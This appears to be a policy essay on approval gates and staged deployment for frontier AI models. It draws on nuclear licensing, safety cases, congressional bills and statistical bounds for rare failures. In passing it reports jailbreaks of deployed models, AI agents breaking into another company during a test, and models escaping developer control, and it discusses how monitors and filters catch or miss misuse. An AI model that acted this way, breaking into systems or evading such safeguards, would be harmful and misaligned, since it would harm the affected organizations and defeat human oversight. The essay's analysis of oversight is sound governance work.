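Amodei can end Anthropic's six-week delay whenever he is satisfied with the company's progress. Since 2023, researchers and some members of Congress have proposed giving that kind of decision to a public agency. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, though both can act against a model after its release.

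### Licenses to train and to deploy

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described several ways to make developers meet safety standards, and many later proposals build on it. The mildest option was voluntary certification, followed by penalties from a supervisory agency. The strictest was to require a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. A developer would get and keep the deployment license by meeting standards such as risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts.

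A deployment license alone does not address theft or internal use before release. A development license could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues cited experimental aircraft and laboratory work with dangerous germs and toxins as precedents for requiring approval before development. When discussing licensing, they mentioned power generation only in a list of industries that need permits.

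The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" supported licensing only for the riskiest AI, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and weaker regulation looks inadequate, and said licensing could be excessive for the models of that time. The evidence of possible large-scale harm is stronger now that OpenAI has rated its own GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Congress is still debating whether weaker regulation would be adequate.

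*Certified Safe* (2024) develops the procedure in more detail, basing it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will develop. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures.
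2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterward.

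The list of requirements resembles the acceptance criteria in Vogtle 3's license, but the NRC attached those when it issued the license, while the AI regulator would write its list during the model's training. Waiting until then suits a product whose abilities are hard to predict. However, a developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning what it has to prove, and would then have a strong reason to push for an easier list.

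#### From notice to approval

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more gradual approach. It starts with duties to inform the government, each of which could become stricter as models grow more dangerous.

| Duty to inform | Stricter version | Possible end point |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of a very large training run | Submit a risk assessment | The regulator approves the run |
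| Describe security measures | Meet fixed security standards | The state's security agencies advise and support the company |
| Report large data centers | Send usage reports to auditors | Government inspections |
| Share safety test results | Allow independent tests | The regulator authorizes the release |

These duties would apply to models trained with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. Regulators would rather base the threshold on a model's dangerous abilities, but they often learn of those only after training, whereas they can calculate the computing power in advance. Belfield compares the risk assessment to the safety arguments that nuclear plants must submit.

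When he wrote the paper, American developers already had to notify the government under an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the United States would have to restore the notice requirement before it could move on to requiring approval.

#### What the proposals take from nuclear regulation

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) borrows more directly from the NRC, which it treats as one of three templates for approving frontier AI, alongside the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An AI developer would have to justify releasing a model before starting to develop it, under a process patterned on the NRC's construction permit and operating license.

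That is a stricter requirement than the NRC's for reactor owners, who submitted only a preliminary safety analysis before construction. Engineers could also predict the behavior of an unbuilt water-cooled reactor far better than developers can predict the abilities of an untrained model. Requiring a preliminary safety case before training and a full one before release would be closer to nuclear practice and easier for developers to comply with.

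No published proposal appears to be based on the low-power license or power ascension. The closest is a standard that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, under which developers would avoid large jumps in ability between one generation of models and the next. They offered it as good practice for developers, not as a series of stages that a regulator would approve.

### The document a regulator would judge

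*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that regulators could use safety cases to decide whether to approve AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer examines it, and decision-makers use it. Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical sites and railways use safety cases to decide whether a company may build or operate.

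Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for a model that anyone with a free account could use:

- **Objective.** The yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
- **Argument.** The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tried.
- **Evidence.** Experts name the dangerous abilities, and tests and outside attackers check whether the model has them.
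- **Scope.** The case allows for a year of improvement in prompts and tools, and for some extra training. After that, the developer has to write a new one.

It would take about 30 million years of operation without an accident (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷) to show with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate meets the objective of less than one in ten million a year. Reactor engineers can't observe such rare accidents either, but they can estimate the rate by combining measured failure rates for pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have no comparable data, so they have to rely almost entirely on argument.

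The argument in the sketch is also getting harder to use. OpenAI can no longer claim that its flagship model lacks dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, so it would have to argue that its safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues expected this stage and warned that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

A regulator could instead write specific rules, such as a list of required tests. Outsiders can read rules and see whether the regulator applies them evenly, but rules go out of date, and a company has no reason to do more than they require. A safety case leaves the methods to the developer, who usually knows more than the regulator. But a weak case may pass, a reviewer may favor a company, and the agency may come to rely on the industry for its knowledge. Critics in other industries say that safety cases create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues found little evidence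 on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. Buhl and colleagues allowed for a similar start, in which developers would submit safety cases before the agency had the power to block a model. Reviewers could then practice on real cases. The NRC did something comparable when it took its draft list of post-accident requirements to eight plants and dropped some items afterward. The two papers share three authors, so neither provides independent support for the other.

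| Proposal | Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | License to deploy, perhaps also to develop | Compliance with safety standards | A government agency | Power generation, in a list |
| *Certified Safe* | Before training and before deployment | Forecasts of ability, then agreed experiments | A regulator | Little; aviation is the main model |
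| Buhl and colleagues | A major decision, such as deployment | Safety case | Company leaders or a regulator | Safety cases for nuclear licenses |
| Belfield | Eventually, before training and before release | Risk assessment, then independent tests | A regulator | Safety cases and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* | Before development | Safety case for release | A federal agency | Construction permit and operating license |

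### What governments can stop now

The European Union has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Its AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues describe, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission of such a model but do not need its approval to release it.

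Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer a chatbot to the public. The reviews deal largely with political content, so a regulator could learn little from them about how to test whether a model would help with weapons or escape its limits.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Both states can impose penalties, but neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

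In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that adds no legal power. It is voluntary and mostly covers measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that overruled its auditor would therefore breach the accord without breaking the law.

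The UK's AISI and the American CAISI are government institutes with expertise in testing AI models, but they test models that developers choose to give them, and neither can forbid a release. CAISI's tests mattered in June because another part of the government had already stopped the model.

Export controls are the strongest tool Washington has used so far to restrict access to an AI model. They worked within a day, but Congress didn't design them for this purpose. The June order covered only foreign nationals, so if developers learn to check their customers' nationality quickly, a similar order would leave Americans with full access to a model that officials considered dangerous.

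### Bills in Congress

Most of the American bills would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Few would require approval first.

| Proposal | Approval before release? | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Commerce Secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security, after a serious incident | Introduced; in committee |
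| SAFE AI Act | Not announced | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Private draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block unsafe models | The same power | Draft, reported in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would forbid the release of superintelligence | Pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
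| National AI Charter Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Reapproval of the company's charter every ten years | Framework, not yet a bill |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would be the broadest. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill could therefore cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. It would also require independent audits and incident reports.

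The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover a new model on the day of its release, even if the model were far more dangerous than the one it replaced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, although that break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

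Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop an AI model only if it showed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency allowed to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

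Under those rules, the June order against Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed, because by Anthropic's account officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic can fairly say that a judge would have prevented a mistake. But the rules' limits also suit Anthropic, which wrote them, and an attacker might use a flaw before a judge decides.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published an outline of a SAFE AI Act with required safety plans, outside checks and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). (Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal, in which a federal standards agency would lead the testing of models.) The Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models and by overriding state AI laws,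 according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan comes closest to nuclear licensing. Under the plan, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. The plan would also license companies, and Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. It would restrict which other businesses these companies may own and reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These rules for companies have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, and they would make a release gate harder to enact.

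#### Emergency orders and approval gates

An approval requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must wait until it can show that its model is safe. With an emergency order, the government must show that the model is dangerous, and the model stays in use while officials gather evidence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* draws the same contrast, noting that approval aims to prevent an emergency far in advance.

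The NRC has both powers and used both at Diablo Canyon. Most of the bills would give an AI regulator only the second, and only in extreme cases.

Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a strict bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with everyone voting, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Lawmakers also disagree about state laws. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter rules, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes.

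### Objections to approval gates

#### Too few experts

Regulators know less about AI than the companies they would oversee. Schuett and colleagues assume this too, but they think a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. That is plausible, but it only reduces the problem, because someone who can't design a good test for bioweapon knowledge will also struggle to notice that a company's test was too easy.

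The number of decisions might be manageable. Belfield expected regulation to concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year, which makes 5 to 20 training approvals a year. Releases are more frequent. Anthropic released new top models in April, June, September and November 2026, an average of 72 days apart. At that pace, a 180-day review, the period Congress gave the FDA for new drugs in 1962, would still be under way when the next two models were ready.

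A deadline for an agency's review can limit the delay, but it shifts the risk to the public. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Vermont Yankee's license worked in much the same way, since the owner could raise power if the NRC hadn't objected within 96 hours. If an agency has too few reviewers to meet such a deadline, products are approved by default before their review is finished.

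#### Protection for large companies

Licensing can shield established companies from competitors, so those companies' support for it invites suspicion. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The usual reply is to regulate only the largest developers. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that make very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies to help small companies comply. Such a law would barely affect start-ups, so the objection to it is weak. But it could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply as methods improve. *Certified Safe* lists the computing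 threshold among its unsolved problems.

#### Rivals abroad

An approval requirement in one country delays only the companies there. To address this, Belfield proposes controlling the chips needed for frontier training. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. He argues that the chip supply chain is concentrated enough for this to work, with one to three companies controlling many steps.

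Recent American policy doesn't inspire confidence in the plan, because a government that changes its mind about whom to supply can't easily persuade others to accept inspections in return for chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November the department had to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

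The objection is still weaker than its supporters claim. China's leading developers compete while having to pass a government review, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily mean losing the race. A short hold with a known end date burdens a company much less than an open-ended one. Americans would also benefit from checks on the models that most of them use, whatever developers do elsewhere.

#### Models that anyone can download

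Published weights can't be recalled, so an approval requirement would have to apply before publication, and an American one couldn't stop a foreign company from publishing. Belfield would apply the requirement earlier, at the training run, but that again depends on control of the chips. Anderljung and colleagues also favor defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. The objection that foreign companies could still publish weights is most serious for a requirement meant to last, and matters less for one meant to give defenders a few months' head start.

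### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise, the news agency ANI reported. The arrangement looks a little like the NRC's use of resident inspectors.

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn more than those who test a finished model for a few days before its release. They can watch training, see how the company uses a model internally, and ask why it dropped a test. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

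The evaluators lack the legal powers that make NRC inspectors hard to ignore. The law gives the NRC access to plants, and the agency can order a shutdown if its inspectors find something serious. Seabrook's operator kept its reactor shut for six months after the failed test because it needed its next license from the agency whose inspectors had objected. An AI company, however, can narrow an evaluator's access, limit what the evaluator publishes or end the arrangement, unless a contract prevents it. An evaluator whose advice a developer ignored could resign and perhaps go to the press.

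Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators part of that backing. They would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Officials now get such warnings only if a company or an employee chooses to speak. However, the 72-hour rule covers only emergencies, so it would not require an evaluator to tell the government that a developer had skipped half of its planned tests if nothing dangerous had turned up yet.

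## Raising the use of an AI model in steps under a regulator

Most of the bills before Congress would give the government one decision about a model, either at its release or in an emergency. None appears to divide the period after release into stages that a regulator controls, as the NRC did with the restart of Three Mile Island 1. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) comes closer by proposing that regulators control the access tiers that developers now run themselves, with users sorted by whether they want to learn, explore or do frontier work. But sorting users by purpose does not determine when experience with one group justifies admitting the next.

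The design below addresses that second job. It covers one model that stays on its developer's servers and whose weights never change, so every increase is a usage step. The numbers are illustrative, and no agency or company has tried them.

### Four steps for one model

| Step | Users and limits | Minimum time | Results needed to move on | Who releases the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vetted testers | 200 named testers; isolated computers with no real targets | 2 weeks | No universal jailbreak; filters stop 99 percent of a secret set of attacks; a shutdown drill and an outside response exercise succeed | Regulator |
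| 2. Capped organizations | 100 organizations, 10,000 people, 1 million sessions; the model acts only inside their own systems and keeps no memory between sessions | 4 weeks | No serious event; monitors catch 90 percent of planted misuse; minor failures stay within ten times the forecast | Regulator |
| 3. General access, restricted tools | Anyone; the model can write and search but can't send, buy or run code on outside systems, and keeps no memory; 10 million sessions, then 100 million, then 1 billion | 6 weeks, 2 at each level | Serious events stay under a limit set for each level; the developer blocks new attack techniques within 24 hours | Developer between levels, after giving the regulator 96 hours; regulator at the end |
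| 4. Full access | All tools; filters on the most dangerous requests stay on | None | A short risk review every three months | No further hold |

A serious event here means lasting harm to one person or organization, such as a large fraud or a successful break-in at a company. Catastrophes need separate treatment, because no realistic number of sessions can show that they are rare enough.

The minimum periods add up to twelve weeks, about as long as Vogtle 3 took to go from first criticality to full power. The public would get the model after six weeks.

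| Part of the design | Origin |
|---|---|
| The regulator releases the main holds and the developer the smaller ones | Reactors: the NRC's finding before fuel loading, then the owner's own holds |
| Required results and forecasts, both written down before the step | Reactors: acceptance criteria and test predictions |
| 96 hours for the regulator to object | Reactors: Vermont Yankee's license |
| Shutdown drill and response exercise | Reactors: trip tests and the emergency exercise required before going above 5 percent |
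| Vetted users, and filters that differ by user | AI developers' practice in 2026 |
| Three-month reviews | A suggestion by Anderljung and colleagues |
| Step sizes, minimum periods, planted misuse, the ban on memory | Invented for this example |

The regulator's hold at the end of Step 3 is closer to French than to American practice, since the NRC normally imposes no further holds after it issues the full-power license.

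If a model misses a required result, the regulator needs choices other than refusal. Belfield lists more tests, more safeguards, or further training. Further training changes the weights, so the developer would have to return to Step 1, at least for a shortened round. Adding a filter would require repeating only the filter tests.

No American agency could run this scheme today. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for agencies to inspect frontier models before their release but gave the government no power to block one, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). Congress would have to give the regulator the power to impose holds.

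### Limited use compared with low power

The NRC judged low-power operation safer because the core holds less radioactive material, the safety systems have less to do and the operators have more time to respond. Limiting the use of an AI model similarly reduces the possible harm and the load on safeguards to some extent, and gives staff some extra time to respond to problems.

The first reason applies well to harms that grow with the number of sessions, such as bad medical advice, faulty code and small frauds. If one session in 100,000 causes such harm, 1 million sessions lead to about 10 cases and 1 billion lead to about 10,000. A cap on sessions reduces the total in proportion, much as running a reactor at 5 percent power reduces the iodine in its core.

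A cap on the number of users makes harm that a single user could cause, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, far less likely but no less severe. Suppose one person in 10 million would attempt such harm and could succeed with the model's help. The chance that a group of 10,000 users includes such a person is about 0.1 percent, while a group of 300 million would include about 30. At a reactor, low power reduces both the chance of a release of radioactive material and its size.

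Restricting a model's tools comes closer to reducing a reactor's radioactive inventory. A model that can only write text to its user can't carry out an attack by itself, so the worst outcome of a session is less severe. This helps most with cyberattacks and models that act without permission, and less with biological threats, where the written instructions may be the dangerous part.

The second reason, lighter demands on safeguards, applies to the people who review suspicious sessions. Step 2 would produce about 36,000 sessions a day. If monitors flag 1 percent of them and a reviewer can read 100 a day, four reviewers are enough. The last level of Step 3 would need about 7,000 reviewers. It is therefore best to have people check the automatic monitors while use is low, because later they can't read enough sessions.

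A cleverly worded request is as hard for a filter to recognize among a thousand sessions as among a billion, and public release brings in many more people to write such requests. Anthropic said that company, government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Yet three days after the model's release, the government ordered its suspension over a reported jailbreak.

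The third reason, time, is the weakest. The NRC expected at least ten hours of warning at 5 percent power, but a model can give a harmful answer in seconds, and nobody can take it back. A small group does help the developer respond to the next attempt, because the developer can identify and call every user, and a jailbreak has fewer people through whom to spread. But someone who learns something dangerous in the first week may not use it for a year, and no practical minimum length for a step would cover that delay. The developer also has to keep records for long enough. Anthropic kept Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so the first logs of a six-week step would expire before the step ended.

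### What a clean record allows

Suppose Step 2 ends with no serious event in 1 million sessions. If each session independently has the same chance p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So the rate is below 3 per million with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement.

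A clean first million sessions can't show whether the rate of serious events is 3 per million, the top of the range, or one in 10 million. At the lower rate, the first million sessions would be clean nine times out of ten. The next 10 million sessions would produce about one serious event at that rate, and about 30 at the higher rate.

The size of the next step decides how much this uncertainty matters.

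| Size of each step, compared with all sessions so far | Serious events it could bring | Steps needed to go from 1 million to 1 billion sessions | Time at two weeks a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 24 | 48 weeks |
| Equal | 3 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| Ten times | 30 | 3 | 6 weeks |

The table assumes that no step turns up a problem. The design uses tenfold steps, which are tolerable only because each serious event harms one person or organization. If a single event could harm thousands, the regulator would need smaller steps, closer to those in the first row, and the model would be out of date before it reached the public.

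Some events will probably occur in step 3, so it needs a limit above zero. Three events in 10 million sessions would give an upper bound of about 8 per 10 million, so the next 100 million sessions could have up to about 80 events.

Software companies face a milder version of this problem when they release a new feature to a growing share of their customers. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) proposes setting a budget for the total harm a release may do, then expanding the release as fast as possible while keeping the chance of exhausting that budget low. A regulator could set such a budget for minor failures, which are common enough to measure. Setting one for serious events would be harder, because the regulator would have to announce how many victims it would accept.

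#### Four ways the number can mislead

The million sessions come from only 10,000 people. If misuse depends mostly on who the user is, the effective sample size is 10,000, and the upper bound is 3 dangerous users per 10,000, or 90,000 among 300 million users. Step 2 also admits only vetted people, so its clean record is very little evidence about malice, though it is decent evidence about accidents.

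Monitors also miss some serious events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a report of zero events means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. If monitors catch half of all serious events, the bound doubles to 6 per million. To measure the share they catch, testers plant misuse in Step 2 by hiding known bad sessions among the real ones and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors find 90 percent, the bound is 3.3 per million.

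The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions and estimates incidents under each by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. In its tests, Google's Gemma model failed to refuse 14.14 percent of the time. Over a million similar requests, that would be about 141,000 incidents under the definitions that include every missing refusal, and possibly far fewer under the definition that includes only harmful answers. A regulator has to choose the definition before the step begins, or the developer will be tempted to choose it afterward.

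Finally, repeated checking weakens the guarantee. A regulator who checks the figures every Monday and approves the first time they look good will approve too early more than 5 percent of the time, because the 95 percent guarantee applies to a single check planned in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often someone checks it. It covers only new kinds of failure because developers can often fix the kinds they know.

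The Good-Turing estimate of 1953 is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next session will show a new type of failure. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 40 types have each appeared once in a million sessions, about 40 of the next million sessions will show a new type. On records of real coding sessions, Li and colleagues got tighter bounds with their own method than with a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checks. Their basic method assumes that the test sessions resemble later use. They can adjust for a known difference, but nobody knows beforehand what the public will ask.

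#### Forecasts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offered a way to give AI evaluators the kind of prediction that reactor crews check their results against. The researchers measured the probability that a test request would produce a harmful answer each time it was sent, rather than just recording whether it did. This probability is close to zero for most requests but higher for a few, and the highest values rise in a regular pattern as the number of different requests grows. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

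When the method forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. It underestimated the risk of the most dangerous request in a larger set 34 percent of the time. Unlike real attackers, those in the misuse tests didn't learn from their failures. Forecasts that are off by a factor of ten would be useless for a reactor core, but they are good enough to expose a filter that fails a hundred times more often than its developer predicted. Step 2 therefore requires only that minor failures stay within ten times the forecast.

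### Rare catastrophes

Even if the public accepted one AI catastrophe a century, the rule of three would require 300 years of full use without one to show that the rate was no higher. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that developers often can't demonstrate very high reliability in critical software before it goes into operation. Raising use in steps doesn't remove this limit, however many steps there are.

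The alternative is to split a catastrophe into the stages an attacker or an AI agent would have to complete, and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests prove. For example, if an agent fails all ten of its attempts at each stage of a four-stage task, the paper asks how many attempts it could make in real use before the chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

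The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The gap widens as use grows. For a four-stage task, making 10,000 times as many attempts requires about 10 times as much testing if failures erase progress, and about 10,000 times as much if they don't.

This is why Steps 2 and 3 ban memory. The ban is a weak barrier, because a patient user can save the model's work and paste it into a new session. A careful regulator would assume that agents keep their progress, and would limit how many attempts one account can make. The calculation also assumes that the agent never does better in the real world than it did from the same point in the test, which the test can't check. For catastrophes, a regulator would therefore have to rely mainly on tests of the model's abilities and on the developer's safety case. The usage steps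 would add evidence about whether the filters and monitors work on real people.

### Going back down

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can reduce the model's use at any time, as a reactor crew can lower power. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five types of reduction: restricting certain users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, disabling features, forbidding some applications, and shutting the model down. It suggests triggering some of these automatically when a failure could spread faster than people can react.

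Companies have withdrawn models quickly when few customers depended on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once other businesses had built products on it, because doing so could break those products and send those businesses to a competitor.

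The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first large test. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* called it the first known case of a leading AI company taking a public model offline on the US government's instructions. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it along with everyone else. Anthropic showed that it could switch off a model with hundreds of millions of potential users within hours, but it had no intermediate step to fall back on. The order covered only foreign nationals, and the company couldn't tell which users they were, so it shut off access for everyone.

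The design provides that step. A developer that has checked the identity of 10,000 people in Step 2 can close general access and keep serving them. The models came back along this path in reverse. After the government's approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on 1 July it restored Fable 5 to the public. Three rules would make such moves routine:

- The developer can step down whenever it likes, without permission.
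- If serious events in any week exceed three times the forecast, access drops one step automatically.
- Going back up requires the same approval as the first time.

The last rule may make a developer hesitate to step down, because it would need permission to return. Seabrook's operator accepted such a condition in 1989, but it still needed its next license from the NRC. An AI developer that steps down voluntarily and reports the cause should get a fast review, perhaps a few days long.

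Shutting down a model does not remove all the danger, just as a reactor still produces decay heat after operators scram it. Users keep the code, instructions and stolen passwords the model has already given them. A shutdown can also cause harm if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. Anderljung and colleagues advised against uses in which a quick withdrawal would be dangerous, unless users have a reliable substitute. A regulator could require a substitute before Step 3 and test it in the shutdown drill. Withdrawing a model also prevents researchers from repeating experiments on it, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out, so they need some protection too.

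### Published weights

Staged increases in use don't work after a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't limit, monitor or withdraw the copies on other people's computers. Publication is therefore the only step in use that can't be reversed. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because such restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The evidence also stops, since nobody can count the sessions or serious events on published copies.

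A regulator could require a developer to complete all four steps before publishing a model. The resulting record would be useful, but it would describe the model with its filters on, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The model should therefore be tested after a skilled person has removed its safeguards and retrained it for a harmful task, and it should be published only if it passes. When the risk assessment is inconclusive, Anderljung and colleagues suggested restricting the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and watching for about 12 months for new techniques that make the model more dangerous.

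Theft of the weights has the same effect as publishing them. If it happens during Step 1, the limit of 200 testers no longer protects anyone, so the developer has to prove that its security is adequate before the first step. A leak from one developer can also weaken another's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers use a leaked model to find ways past the filters of a stronger one, until the stronger model's developer has to withdraw it.

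### The equivalent of an offsite plan

Before a reactor may exceed 5 percent power, the surrounding communities need a workable emergency plan, and FEMA evaluates the state and local parts. The closest equivalent at an AI company is what Anthropic promised when Fable 5 returned. It said it would have a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, run a program for security researchers to submit them, and quickly notify the government of serious ones. These measures mostly correspond to a reactor's onsite plan, with the addition of notifying the authorities.

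The offsite part would cover the organizations that would have to cope with the damage. For a model that can write attack code, these are the banks, utilities, hospitals and software suppliers that would need to repair their systems fast. For one that could help make a pathogen, they are public health laboratories and DNA synthesis companies. A plan would name contacts at each, specify what the developer must tell them and how soon, and list the defenses they need beforehand.

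An exercise would show whether the plan works. The regulator might announce on a Friday evening that a universal jailbreak is circulating. The developer would have to block it or step down to a lower level of use, reach the fifty largest utilities, and give them enough detail to look for attacks. A different agency should judge the result, as FEMA does for reactors. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would be a reasonable choice to judge exercises about attacks on computers.

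The exercise should come earlier than it does for reactors. The NRC could let plants run at low power without an approved offsite emergency plan because an accident at low power would release so little radioactive material. Capping the number of users doesn't reduce the worst harm a single user could do, so the design puts the exercise in Step 1, before any outside organization uses the model for real work. If a model showed no dangerous ability in any test, the exercise could wait until Step 3.

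Suffolk County kept the Shoreham nuclear plant from full power for years by refusing to take part in emergency planning. A utility or an industry group could similarly block an AI product by refusing to take part in an exercise. The rule should require the developer to offer a workable plan and let the regulator accept it if others won't cooperate, as the NRC eventually did.

### Objections and replies

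One objection is that the steps keep a useful product from people who would benefit. Twelve weeks is a long time when a company replaces its best model about every ten weeks, and some of the people waiting are programmers trying to fix the flaws that attackers are looking for. However, defenders get the model in Step 2, and everyone else gets most of it after six weeks. Models that show no sign of dangerous ability should skip the steps. These measures answer most of the objection, but they depend on the regulator meeting its deadlines, and an understaffed one might not.

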